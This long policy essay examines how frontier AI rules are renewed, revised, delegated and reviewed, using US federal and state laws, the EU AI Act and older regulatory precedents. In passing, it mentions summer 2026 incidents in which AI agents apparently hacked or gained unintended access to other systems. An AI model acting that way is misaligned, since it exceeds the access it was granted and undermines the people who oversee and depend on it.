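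Anyone who can block a renewal can ask for something in return for letting it pass. In 2002 Congress created a three-year federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which it has renewed several times. At the end of 2014 a single senator held up the renewal and the programme lapsed. Congress revived it twelve days later in an act that also loosened rules on financial derivatives. A sunset clause makes legislators vote on whether to keep a law, but it doesn't require them to review how the law has worked.

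Legislatures sometimes renew temporary laws out of habit. The ban on new federal safety rules for commercial spaceflight passengers, which ICLE presents as a model, was due to end in 2012. Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, and after some short extensions to 2028. ICLE credits the policy with giving investors a stable and predictable environment, but a company that relied on the original end date would have prepared for rules that were never issued.

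Like a scheduled review, a sunset clause discourages spending on compliance systems as the law's expiry date approaches. Suppose a developer can spend $12 million to automate the reporting a law requires and save $5 million a year while the law is in force. With three years left, it would save $15 million, so it builds the system. With two years left, it builds only if the law has more than a 13 percent chance of being renewed for another three years. With one year left, that chance must be above 47 percent. Deciding on renewal early, say a year before the law expires, would prevent most of this delay in investment.

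Expiry is more awkward when the expiring law suspends other laws. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced audits every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). When the freeze ended, New York's reporting duties could have come back into force. A developer would have had to choose between paying for an incident team it didn't need during the freeze and rebuilding one later. States could also have spent the three years writing stricter laws to take effect afterwards.

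### Federal reversals, 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, mainly because AI models were improving rapidly. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government. The order also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to federal officials. Leading developers had some warning, because Biden had negotiated voluntary safety commitments with them that July and September.

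President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, within hours of taking office. The election explains the revocation better than any new evidence about AI's risks. Developers could have anticipated it, because the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, which left its survival dependent on a close election. Complying had cost them relatively little, since the order mostly required them to report tests and security measures they had their own reasons to carry out.

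The same administration then partly reversed course in response to new evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared able to find weaknesses in much of the world's software, and the Treasury secretary called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms. On 2 June Trump signed an order that lets developers volunteer their most advanced models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

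Lobbying probably shaped the details. A draft from May had allowed 90 days for the review, and Trump cancelled a signing ceremony that several companies had planned to attend, saying he did not want to risk America's lead over China. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who attributes the delay to pushback from industry, including the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. After Mythos, a developer could have guessed that some review was coming, but not how long it would last.

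Even after the order was signed, many developers could not tell what it meant for them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien he worried about the order's vague description of which models would qualify and about how much discretion it gave the director of the National Security Agency. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had not published its framework for the reviews and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Companies can't prepare for requirements they haven't seen, even though the law may not require a voluntary scheme to be public.

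### The attempts to override state law

The attempts to override state AI laws have been easier to follow. Most of them failed, and the proposals in Congress became narrower.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Ten-year freeze | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits against states and loss of some broadband money | In force |
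| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | No vote on the House floor |
| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Conflicting state laws would give way to a federal scheme | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Under revision |
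| November 2026 | Trahan's revised plan for the same act | Only less protective state laws would give way | Full text unpublished |

Industry lobbying drove much of the effort, and opposition from both parties stopped the broadest versions. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. After the 99 to 1 vote, a developer had good reason to expect state laws to survive for some time.

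The order of 11 December 2025 did not change that. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but Mondaq notes that only Congress can override them, and California's SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks later. The administration has had more success discouraging new laws. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that Fiefia's AI safety bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against, but it died in the Senate. A developer could therefore rely on the laws already in force but knew much less about which other states would pass similar ones.

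The November elections changed the direction of the federal bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. The roundup also cites a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so developers could have expected the override to weaken, though perhaps not by this much.

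Trahan's revision would give developers a national minimum but no maximum. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Deadlines are easy to compare, because 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. An Illinois audit of a company's compliance is much harder to compare with, say, a federal audit that focuses on how the company tests its models.

### The accord of September 2026

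On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord carries no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and does not specify what the auditors must test.

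The agent incidents of that summer help explain why the government wanted to act, and they influenced the text, which asks companies to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. The administration's preferences explain why it chose a promise over a rule. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The six companies could foresee the terms much better than smaller developers could.

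The accord set its deadlines at short notice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of their board committees by the same date. Illinois gave far longer notice of its audit. The short notice matters less under the accord because a company that misses a date breaks no law, but this also makes the promise less valuable to the public.

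Signing the accord has its own risks. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The accord also gives developers no protection from later laws, since it says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

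It may be more useful as a forecast. Outside audits appear in the accord, in the Illinois law and in the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced together. A developer that starts preparing for one in 2027 is unlikely to waste all its work, whoever receives the auditor's report.

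## Who is allowed to change the rule

A legislature can let another body make smaller changes to a law while keeping the power to repeal it. For frontier AI, that body could be an agency, a committee that writes technical standards, or a private organisation that tests models under a government licence. Any of them may suffer from capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

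| Who revises the rule | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Main route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Months to years, if it acts at all | Limited; members rely on staff and witnesses | Voters can remove members | Lobbying of a few decisive members |
| Agency | Several months to several years | Deeper, if it can pay for technical staff | Courts, public comment, legislative oversight | Daily contact with firms that may later hire its staff |
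| Standards body | Often several years | Deep | Weak; nobody elects the committee | Large companies can afford to send more experts |
| Private verifier | Possibly weeks | Deep on testing | Its licence and its contracts | Clients choose it and pay it |

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that a legislature could put a general definition in the statute and let an agency maintain a more technical one. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, while an agency can write more detailed rules and update them more easily.

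### Delegating because circumstances change

The usual reason for delegating is that the agency knows more than the legislature. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (2014), political scientists Steven Callander and Keith Krehbiel give another reason, which would hold even if the agency knew no more. When changing circumstances alter the effects of a fixed law, a legislature that needs broad agreement often can't correct the drift, because some members like the new result.

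Suppose two groups of legislators must both agree before a law can change. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, one group wants 40 and the other wants 60, so they pass a law with an effective strictness of 50. Changes in technology will then move its effective strictness to either 40 or 60, with equal probability. In either case, one group will have what it wants and will block any correction.

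If each group's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants, each faces a loss of either 0 or 400, which averages 200. An agency that always brought the effect back to 50 would cut the loss to 100 for both. Both would accept an agency with any target between about 46 and 54. But they have to agree before the drift happens, because afterwards the luckier group has no reason to delegate.

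The compute threshold in the American state laws is likely to drift in this way. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then some legislators will want to raise the threshold, while others will welcome the law's wider coverage.

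The example also shows that a firm may find a changing text easier to plan around than a fixed one. The firm always faces a strictness of 50 when the agency can revise the text, but if the wording is fixed, it doesn't know whether the effect will be 40 or 60. This advantage disappears if each new governor appoints an agency head with different aims, so delegation usually needs limits like those of bounded discretion.

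### How California withdrew the power

California twice considered giving an agency this power and decided against it. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, starting by January 2027, according to the legislative database LegiPlex. The agency could have changed only the computation threshold. The bill itself also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train, so the agency could not have extended the law to models that cost less. If the agency had issued no regulation, the original computation threshold of 10²⁶ would have stayed in force.

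After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In their draft report of March 2025, they recommended that thresholds be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification" (quoted in *From Veto to Victory*, a note by the law firm BCLP). Earlier versions of SB 53 provided this flexibility by letting the attorney general adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covered.

Legislators removed that power shortly before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, lists the removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments dropped an audit planned for 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the attorney general's power was replaced with yearly recommendations from the Department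 of Technology, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

Companies had good reason to prefer this. California's attorney general is an elected politician who also enforces SB 53, so the same person could have widened the law and then sued the companies it newly covered. The Department of Technology mainly oversees the state's own computer projects and can't bring such a case. But the amendment meant that only the legislature could change the threshold.

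The department reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the California Department of Technology, the law requires it to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must align with a federal definition as far as the purposes of the state law allow.
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
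- whether a developer can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, that the law will cover it
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can check the answer

The last three all aim to make the definitions easy to apply, which builds predictability into the law's update procedure. That aim could conflict with the department's other task of keeping the definitions technically accurate. A definition based on whether a model can break into computer networks might reflect the danger better than one based on computation, but developers could not apply it until they had trained the model.

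The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, showed no filing in August 2026, and there was no news of one by early December. Developers therefore don't yet know whether the department will recommend changes. The department accepted public comments only until 1 June, so commenters could not discuss July's Hugging Face breach.

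In any case, the department could not repair the fault that the breach exposed. The office of the Governor of California (2025) described the department's job as recommending updates "to the law", but the statute only lets it recommend changes to the three definitions, and "critical safety incident" is not one of them. The late amendments narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. For instance, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. This probably explains why the state said the breach did not have to be reported.

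Most California bills take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), so a recommendation made in January 2027 will normally bind nobody before January 2028. That gives developers useful notice, but the legislature can also make changes the department didn't recommend.

In November 2026, a different part of the state government proposed much larger changes. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, calls for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing, and a power to limit the use of AI models to design their successors. The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend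 it. The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

None of this is law, but the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Developers had some warning in February, when Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted that audits could return under the next governor, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports. A developer that followed only the department's yearly review would have missed all of this. Changes are rarer and slower when the power stays in the legislature, but they are no smaller.

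SB 53 kept one small delegated power. The Office of Emergency Services can designate federal incident reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, and developers can then comply with the state law by following those rules. If Congress adopts such rules, the state can remove the duplication without passing a new law.

### The EU's threshold

The EU chose the arrangement California rejected. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations by delegated act, to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of a model's capabilities.

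The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. Once it adopts the act, it must send it to the European Parliament and the Council. Each has three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. Either institution can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt these acts. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless either opposes the renewal.

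In California, a new threshold needs the support of the governor and both chambers of the legislature. In the EU, a new threshold takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Parliament can object only by a majority of all its 720 members, which is 361 votes, so a vote of 300 to 200 in favor of objecting would not block the threshold. The Council can object only by a qualified majority of member states.

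A developer gets several months' warning of a change, but the Act doesn't limit how far the threshold can move. The direction is also hard to predict, because better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. A delegated act can't alter the essential elements of a law, but it would be hard to say how large a change to the threshold would do so.

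The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission considers factors such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people use it. A developer whose model is just below the threshold therefore has to watch for both a new threshold and a decision about its own model. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that it does not pose such a risk.

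### A code that can change without the law

Most of the AI Act's duties for these models are general, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Code of Practice on general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet them. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework, test their models, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report to the AI Office.

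The code is voluntary, but companies have good reasons to sign it. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Because the details are outside the Act, the AI Office can organise a revision without a vote in Parliament. If researchers find a better way to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a new version of the code can include it while the legal duty stays the same. The drafters can also remove a test that proves useless, which legislatures rarely find time to do.

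The Act says much less about how a revision should work. It tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews as appropriate, but it sets no notice period and doesn't say whether a company that signed the 2025 code must accept the next version. A signatory that dislikes the new version could leave, but it would then have to defend its methods to the Commission on its own. Developers have some influence over the code because they took part in drafting it and because it would be of little use to the AI Office if the leading companies refused to sign.

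The code does not fully protect signatories even while it stays the same. The Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act requires, and it could find that the code falls short. The code is also meant to be temporary. Once European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard for these duties, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to comply with those duties, which is stronger protection than the code offers. Developers have to build their compliance systems around the code now, even though different people will probably write its replacement.

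### New York's regulator

New York's RAISE Act splits this power between the legislature and a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The compute and revenue thresholds are in the statute, so only the legislature can change who is covered. The office can issue regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements for large developers. A company just below $500 million in revenue can therefore be fairly confident that the office won't bring it under the heavier duties, but a company above that threshold has to expect that it may face more requirements.

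Under New York's administrative procedure law, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule and accept comments for 60 days. It can issue an emergency rule without waiting, but that rule lasts only 90 days unless the agency renews it.

The department's record with banks and insurers is a reasonable guide to how it might regulate AI developers. It proposed cybersecurity rules in September 2016, revised them after companies objected, and put them into effect in March 2017. It formally proposed a major revision in November 2022 and adopted it a year later, but the last new duties did not take effect until November 2025. If the new office worked at that pace, developers would have plenty of notice, but its rules would often be out of date by the time they applied.

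State courts also limit what the office can add. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a ban on smoking in many indoor public places, which a state health council had adopted after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on one. The court held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. Under that precedent, a court would probably uphold a rule requiring an extra quarterly report, but probably not one that restored the ban on releasing dangerous models, which the legislature dropped from the RAISE Act.

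### Private verifiers

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of independent reviewers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI models.

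In 2025, SB 813 would have given developers that earned a certificate a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. By the summer of 2026, the bill had dropped that protection and created a public commission of seven members. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes seats for business, academia, workers, civil society, the accountancy board and the attorney general. The commission would have written a minimum standard based on state law and a more demanding safety standard, and reviewed both at least once a year.

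The final version gives the work to the Government Operations Agency. According to a bill summary at CalMatters, a California news organisation, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to take steps on selecting and regulating the verifiers, and must consult working groups and report to the legislature. It will choose verifiers partly for their ability to identify the metrics and methods behind a risk assessment. Private experts will therefore have more say in what counts as a good test than under the July version, which would have had a public body write the standards.

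Newsom has told state agencies to speed up both laws, but neither requires frontier developers to hire a verifier. Illinois, by contrast, requires them to undergo an audit but has no state register of people qualified to perform one.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and one of the four experts who advised on the November recommendations, has long argued for this kind of arrangement. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), she and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did not achieve those outcomes.

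The argument is that governments have the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable but can't hire enough people who know how to measure it, while companies have those people but not the authority. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, makes the same case in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* and describes a competitive market of licensed experts working to standards that the government sets.

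Private regulators may also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the remark and a possible remedy from the November recommendations, in which the state would assign auditors to companies.

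Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would monitor the results. That works well for frequent harms but badly for rare ones. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2 percent chance. After five years, the strict verifier has about a 98 percent chance of a clean record, and the lenient one has about a 90 percent chance. The government would most likely see no difference between them, although the lenient verifier's clients are four times as dangerous. It would also have to examine the verifiers' methods, which requires some of the expertise it was trying to avoid hiring.

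Licensed verifiers appeal to a developer mainly because it can make a contract with one. The two could agree that the tests in force when a training run begins will still apply when it ends, even if the verifier adopts better tests in the meantime. A legislature can't promise that to one company. But the contract would be worth much less if the state withdrew the verifier's licence before the model was ready, or started assigning verifiers itself.

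### What American courts allow

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, it will probably want an agency to keep the details up to date. Two recent Supreme Court doctrines make this harder. They apply to federal agencies, so they don't directly limit the regulators in California and New York.

For forty years, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that requirement. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

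*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over small electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for them, and in 2010 the department defined "small" as up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The court found the statute unclear and accepted the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today a court would decide for itself which reading of the statute is better, and the department might lose.

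Loper Bright can make the law more stable. The Federal Communications Commission classified cable broadband as a lightly regulated service in 2002, moved broadband to a stricter category in 2015, moved it back in 2017, and returned it to the stricter category in 2024. Each of the last three changes followed a change of president. In January 2025, a federal appeals court relied on Loper Bright to hold that the lighter category was the correct reading of the statute. A later commission can't simply restore the stricter category, so broadband companies can plan with more confidence.

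The same ruling would make the rule harder to revise if the facts changed. If a court decides in 2028 that "frontier model" means a model trained with a lot of computation, an agency can't reinterpret the term in 2030 to include a dangerous model trained with very little. Congress would have to amend the statute. The ruling may also lead agencies to write more cautious rules to avoid being sued.

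The major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can decide a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical statute that tells an agency to define frontier models and update the definition regularly. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until developers find a way to train highly capable models cheaply. The agency then adds a capabilities test. A court could strike down the new test because Congress had not clearly approved such a large extension of the law, even though it had told the agency to update the definition.

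Even without these doctrines, an American agency usually can't act fast. It has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them, and normally let at least 30 days pass between publishing the final rule and putting it into effect. The White House reviews the most important rules, which typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for good cause. The Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait in October 2023 for a rule restricting chip sales to China.

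A power to change only one number can also fail. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

A president can avoid some of these limits by making a scheme voluntary, as the June 2026 order on testing advanced models did. But a president can't change a statute by changing the words officials use. In September, President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the legal definition of "artificial intelligence" stays the same until Congress amends it.

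Congress can avoid most of the trouble by writing a frontier AI law that names the agency allowed to change the definition and lists the measures it may use, which could be computation, cost and measured capabilities. The law could also limit how far the agency may move a threshold in one year. Courts would then have the clear authorisation they ask for, and the agency could respond if computation stopped being a useful measure. Developers would know which measures could bring them under the law, though they would still have to follow the agency's work to know which one applied.

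## Reviews on a fixed schedule

An agency with the power to update a rule may never do so. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report by the risk research centre IRGC, gives an example from Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University. Regulators made manufacturers add extra metal to cast parts when engineers understood metal casting poorly, and the requirement remains even though engineers now understand casting well. Legislatures try to prevent this by requiring reviews of rules on set dates.

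Scheduling a review does not guarantee that the reviewers will have anything new to consider. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) therefore set two conditions for what they call planned adaptation. The government must commit in advance to re-examining an existing rule from scratch, and it must systematically try to produce new knowledge for that purpose.

### A search for examples

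McCray and colleagues looked for such programmes in American federal regulation, mostly on the environment, health and safety. They had reason to expect many, because Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton had all told agencies to review their existing rules. Bush gave agencies 90 days to do it in 1992. Only his review produced a public account of its results, and one of his advisers later found it hard to identify specific changes that followed. In 2002 the White House budget office reported that the public had nominated 71 rules for revision, but the office had apparently abandoned the effort by 2004.

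The researchers listed 32 initiatives, drawn from a bar association report and conversations with lawyers and officials. They dropped more than half, including six promises to review rules every two, three or five years, because they could not confirm that anything had happened or because the changes were minor. They also dropped programmes that only changed rules or only gathered evidence. The federal highway safety agency, for instance, published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

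The five remaining programmes covered air pollution limits, aviation safety, the safety of drugs already on the market, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. In all five, the people who assess the evidence work separately from the people who decide how to respond. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, but another agency certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer and the government of resisting the board's advice. Pressure for these arrangements generally came from outside the agencies.

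The survey was informal and may have missed some programmes. Even the five it found had weaknesses. Doctors had little reason to report side effects of drugs they had prescribed themselves. Both nutrition programmes had lost their regular funding, so they carried out reviews only when someone found sponsors. If a law promises periodic review, a developer should first ask who will pay for it and what happens if nobody carries it out.

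### Air quality

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits six common pollutants in outdoor air. In 1977 Congress told it to review every limit by the end of 1980 and at least every five years after that. According to McCray and colleagues, Congress added this requirement as a last-minute detail while reconciling two versions of a bill, but they consider it probably the most fully developed case of planned adaptation.

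EPA scientists begin a review by summarising the research on a pollutant's health effects. A committee of outside experts checks the summary. EPA's policy staff then set out the options, and the head of the agency decides whether to change the limit. If the decision departs from the committee's advice, the agency must explain why. It must also set the limit on health grounds alone, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that it may not consider the cost of compliance.

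Congress also gave EPA more money for research on airborne particles than the agency had requested, and the National Academy of Sciences helped focus a ten-year programme on the questions EPA would have to answer in coming reviews. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling these particles accounts for roughly two thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. Over several reviews, EPA moved from measuring all suspended particles to measuring those under 10 micrometres, and then added a limit for those under 2.5, because studies had linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness.

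EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after somebody sued. The American Lung Association won a court order in 1994 that led to the first limit on the finest particles in 1997. EPA left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 percent, also under a court order. After thirty years, a company might have thought the old limit was permanent. A court can enforce the deadline but leaves the decision to the agency.

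The scientific committee can influence EPA's limits but cannot veto them. In 2008 it recommended an ozone limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion, and EPA chose 75. In 2011 President Obama stopped the agency from tightening that limit ahead of schedule, partly because the next regular review was approaching, and EPA lowered it to 70 in 2015. An administration can also dismiss the whole committee, as the Biden administration did in 2021 and the second Trump administration did in 2025.

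Even so, the limits have moved in fairly small steps. The annual limit for the finest particles was 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. In November 2025 EPA asked a federal court to strike down the 2024 limit, which would have been quicker than completing another review. Owners of existing factories usually have several years to adjust to a new limit, because EPA must first identify the areas that exceed it and the states must then write plans. But a company seeking a permit for a large new plant may have to meet the new limit almost immediately.

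### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The countries in the treaty can then change its rules by amendment or adjustment.

An amendment can add a new chemical, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment changes the size or timing of cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers. It needs no approval from national parliaments and binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them.

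A country that wants an adjustment must circulate its proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. If 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote, a proposal supported by 80 developing and 20 developed countries reaches two thirds but fails because most developed countries oppose it. The original treaty instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The parties have never needed to vote on an adjustment, but the possibility of losing a vote gives a reluctant country a reason to compromise.

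As evidence of the damage grew, the parties used adjustments to speed up the cuts. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Within five years, a company that had planned to keep selling CFCs indefinitely at half the volume had to plan to sell almost none. In 2007 another adjustment moved the phase-out of HCFCs, which many companies had adopted as substitutes for CFCs, from 2040 to 2030 in developing countries.

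Amendments take longer. The parties agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, another group of substitutes that contribute to global warming, but the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022.

Companies could not have predicted the dates of the cuts, but by 1990 they had a good idea that the rules on CFCs would get stricter. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1988 to stop making them. Firms that had invested early in substitutes gained when the cuts accelerated, because their customers had to switch sooner. Firms that chose HCFCs did worse later. A company may know that the rules for one product will get stricter without knowing how long its replacement will remain legal.

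### Car emissions

In 2012 the EPA set greenhouse gas standards for new cars up to model year 2025. Because nobody could know that far ahead what batteries or petrol would cost, the agency promised a mid-term evaluation. By 1 April 2018 it would decide whether the standards for 2022 to 2025 were still appropriate. If they were not, it would start the process of making them stricter or looser. Thirteen carmakers had supported the programme, and the evaluation was part of what they had been offered.

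At the London conference in January 2016, John Graham of Indiana University pointed out that oil had become much cheaper than officials had expected in 2012, which weakened the original case for the standards. According to IRGC, he also thought the review could be politically difficult.

EPA and two other agencies published a technical report in July 2016. On 30 November, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, EPA proposed to keep the standards and gave the public 30 days to comment. It made the decision final on 12 January 2017, more than a year before the deadline and eight days before Trump took office. Carmakers asked the new administration to reopen the evaluation, and in March it announced that it would. In April 2018, EPA concluded that the same standards were too strict.

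Some states sued, but a federal court dismissed the case because the 2018 decision had not yet changed any standard. In 2020, EPA replaced standards that would have become about 5 percent stricter each year with ones that became 1.5 percent stricter. Under President Biden, it tightened the standards in December 2021, starting with model year 2023, and in 2024 it set standards for model years 2027 to 2032. In February 2026, the second Trump administration withdrew the scientific and legal finding that all these standards depended on and repealed the standards. States and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court. Separate fuel economy rules remained in force, but Congress had reduced the fine for breaking them to zero in 2025.

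A carmaker designing a car for 2025 had therefore prepared for one standard in 2012, a weaker one in 2020 and a stricter one in 2021. Carmakers had helped start this sequence by asking the government to reopen the evaluation, and some later regretted how far it went. In June 2019, seventeen companies asked the president for a compromise and warned of long litigation and instability. Four of them agreed on voluntary standards with California the following month.

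### Why the car review failed

| | Air quality limits | Ozone treaty | Car standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | EPA scientists; outside experts check their work | International expert panels | EPA and two other agencies |
| Must somebody decide? | Yes, every five years, and courts enforce it | No, the parties choose whether to adjust | Yes, once, by April 2018 |
| Direction of change | Either | Either on paper; always towards faster cuts for the main chemicals | Either |
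| Time before a change binds | Usually years for existing plants | Six months to take legal effect; cuts often start years later | Less than four years as planned; about a year in 2021 |

The car evaluation had detailed evidence and a firm deadline but did not give carmakers an answer they could use, partly because EPA both prepared the evidence and judged it. Between January 2017 and April 2018, the agency drew opposite conclusions from much the same technical record, although it also cited lower fuel prices and weak demand for electric cars. An outside committee could not have prevented the reversal, but EPA would have had to explain publicly why it disagreed with the committee.

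EPA's own regulation also required the evaluation, whereas Congress set the five-year air quality schedule by statute. The evaluation happened only once, so the party in office at the time had a strong reason to control the result. A party that loses an air quality review can expect another within five years, at least in theory.

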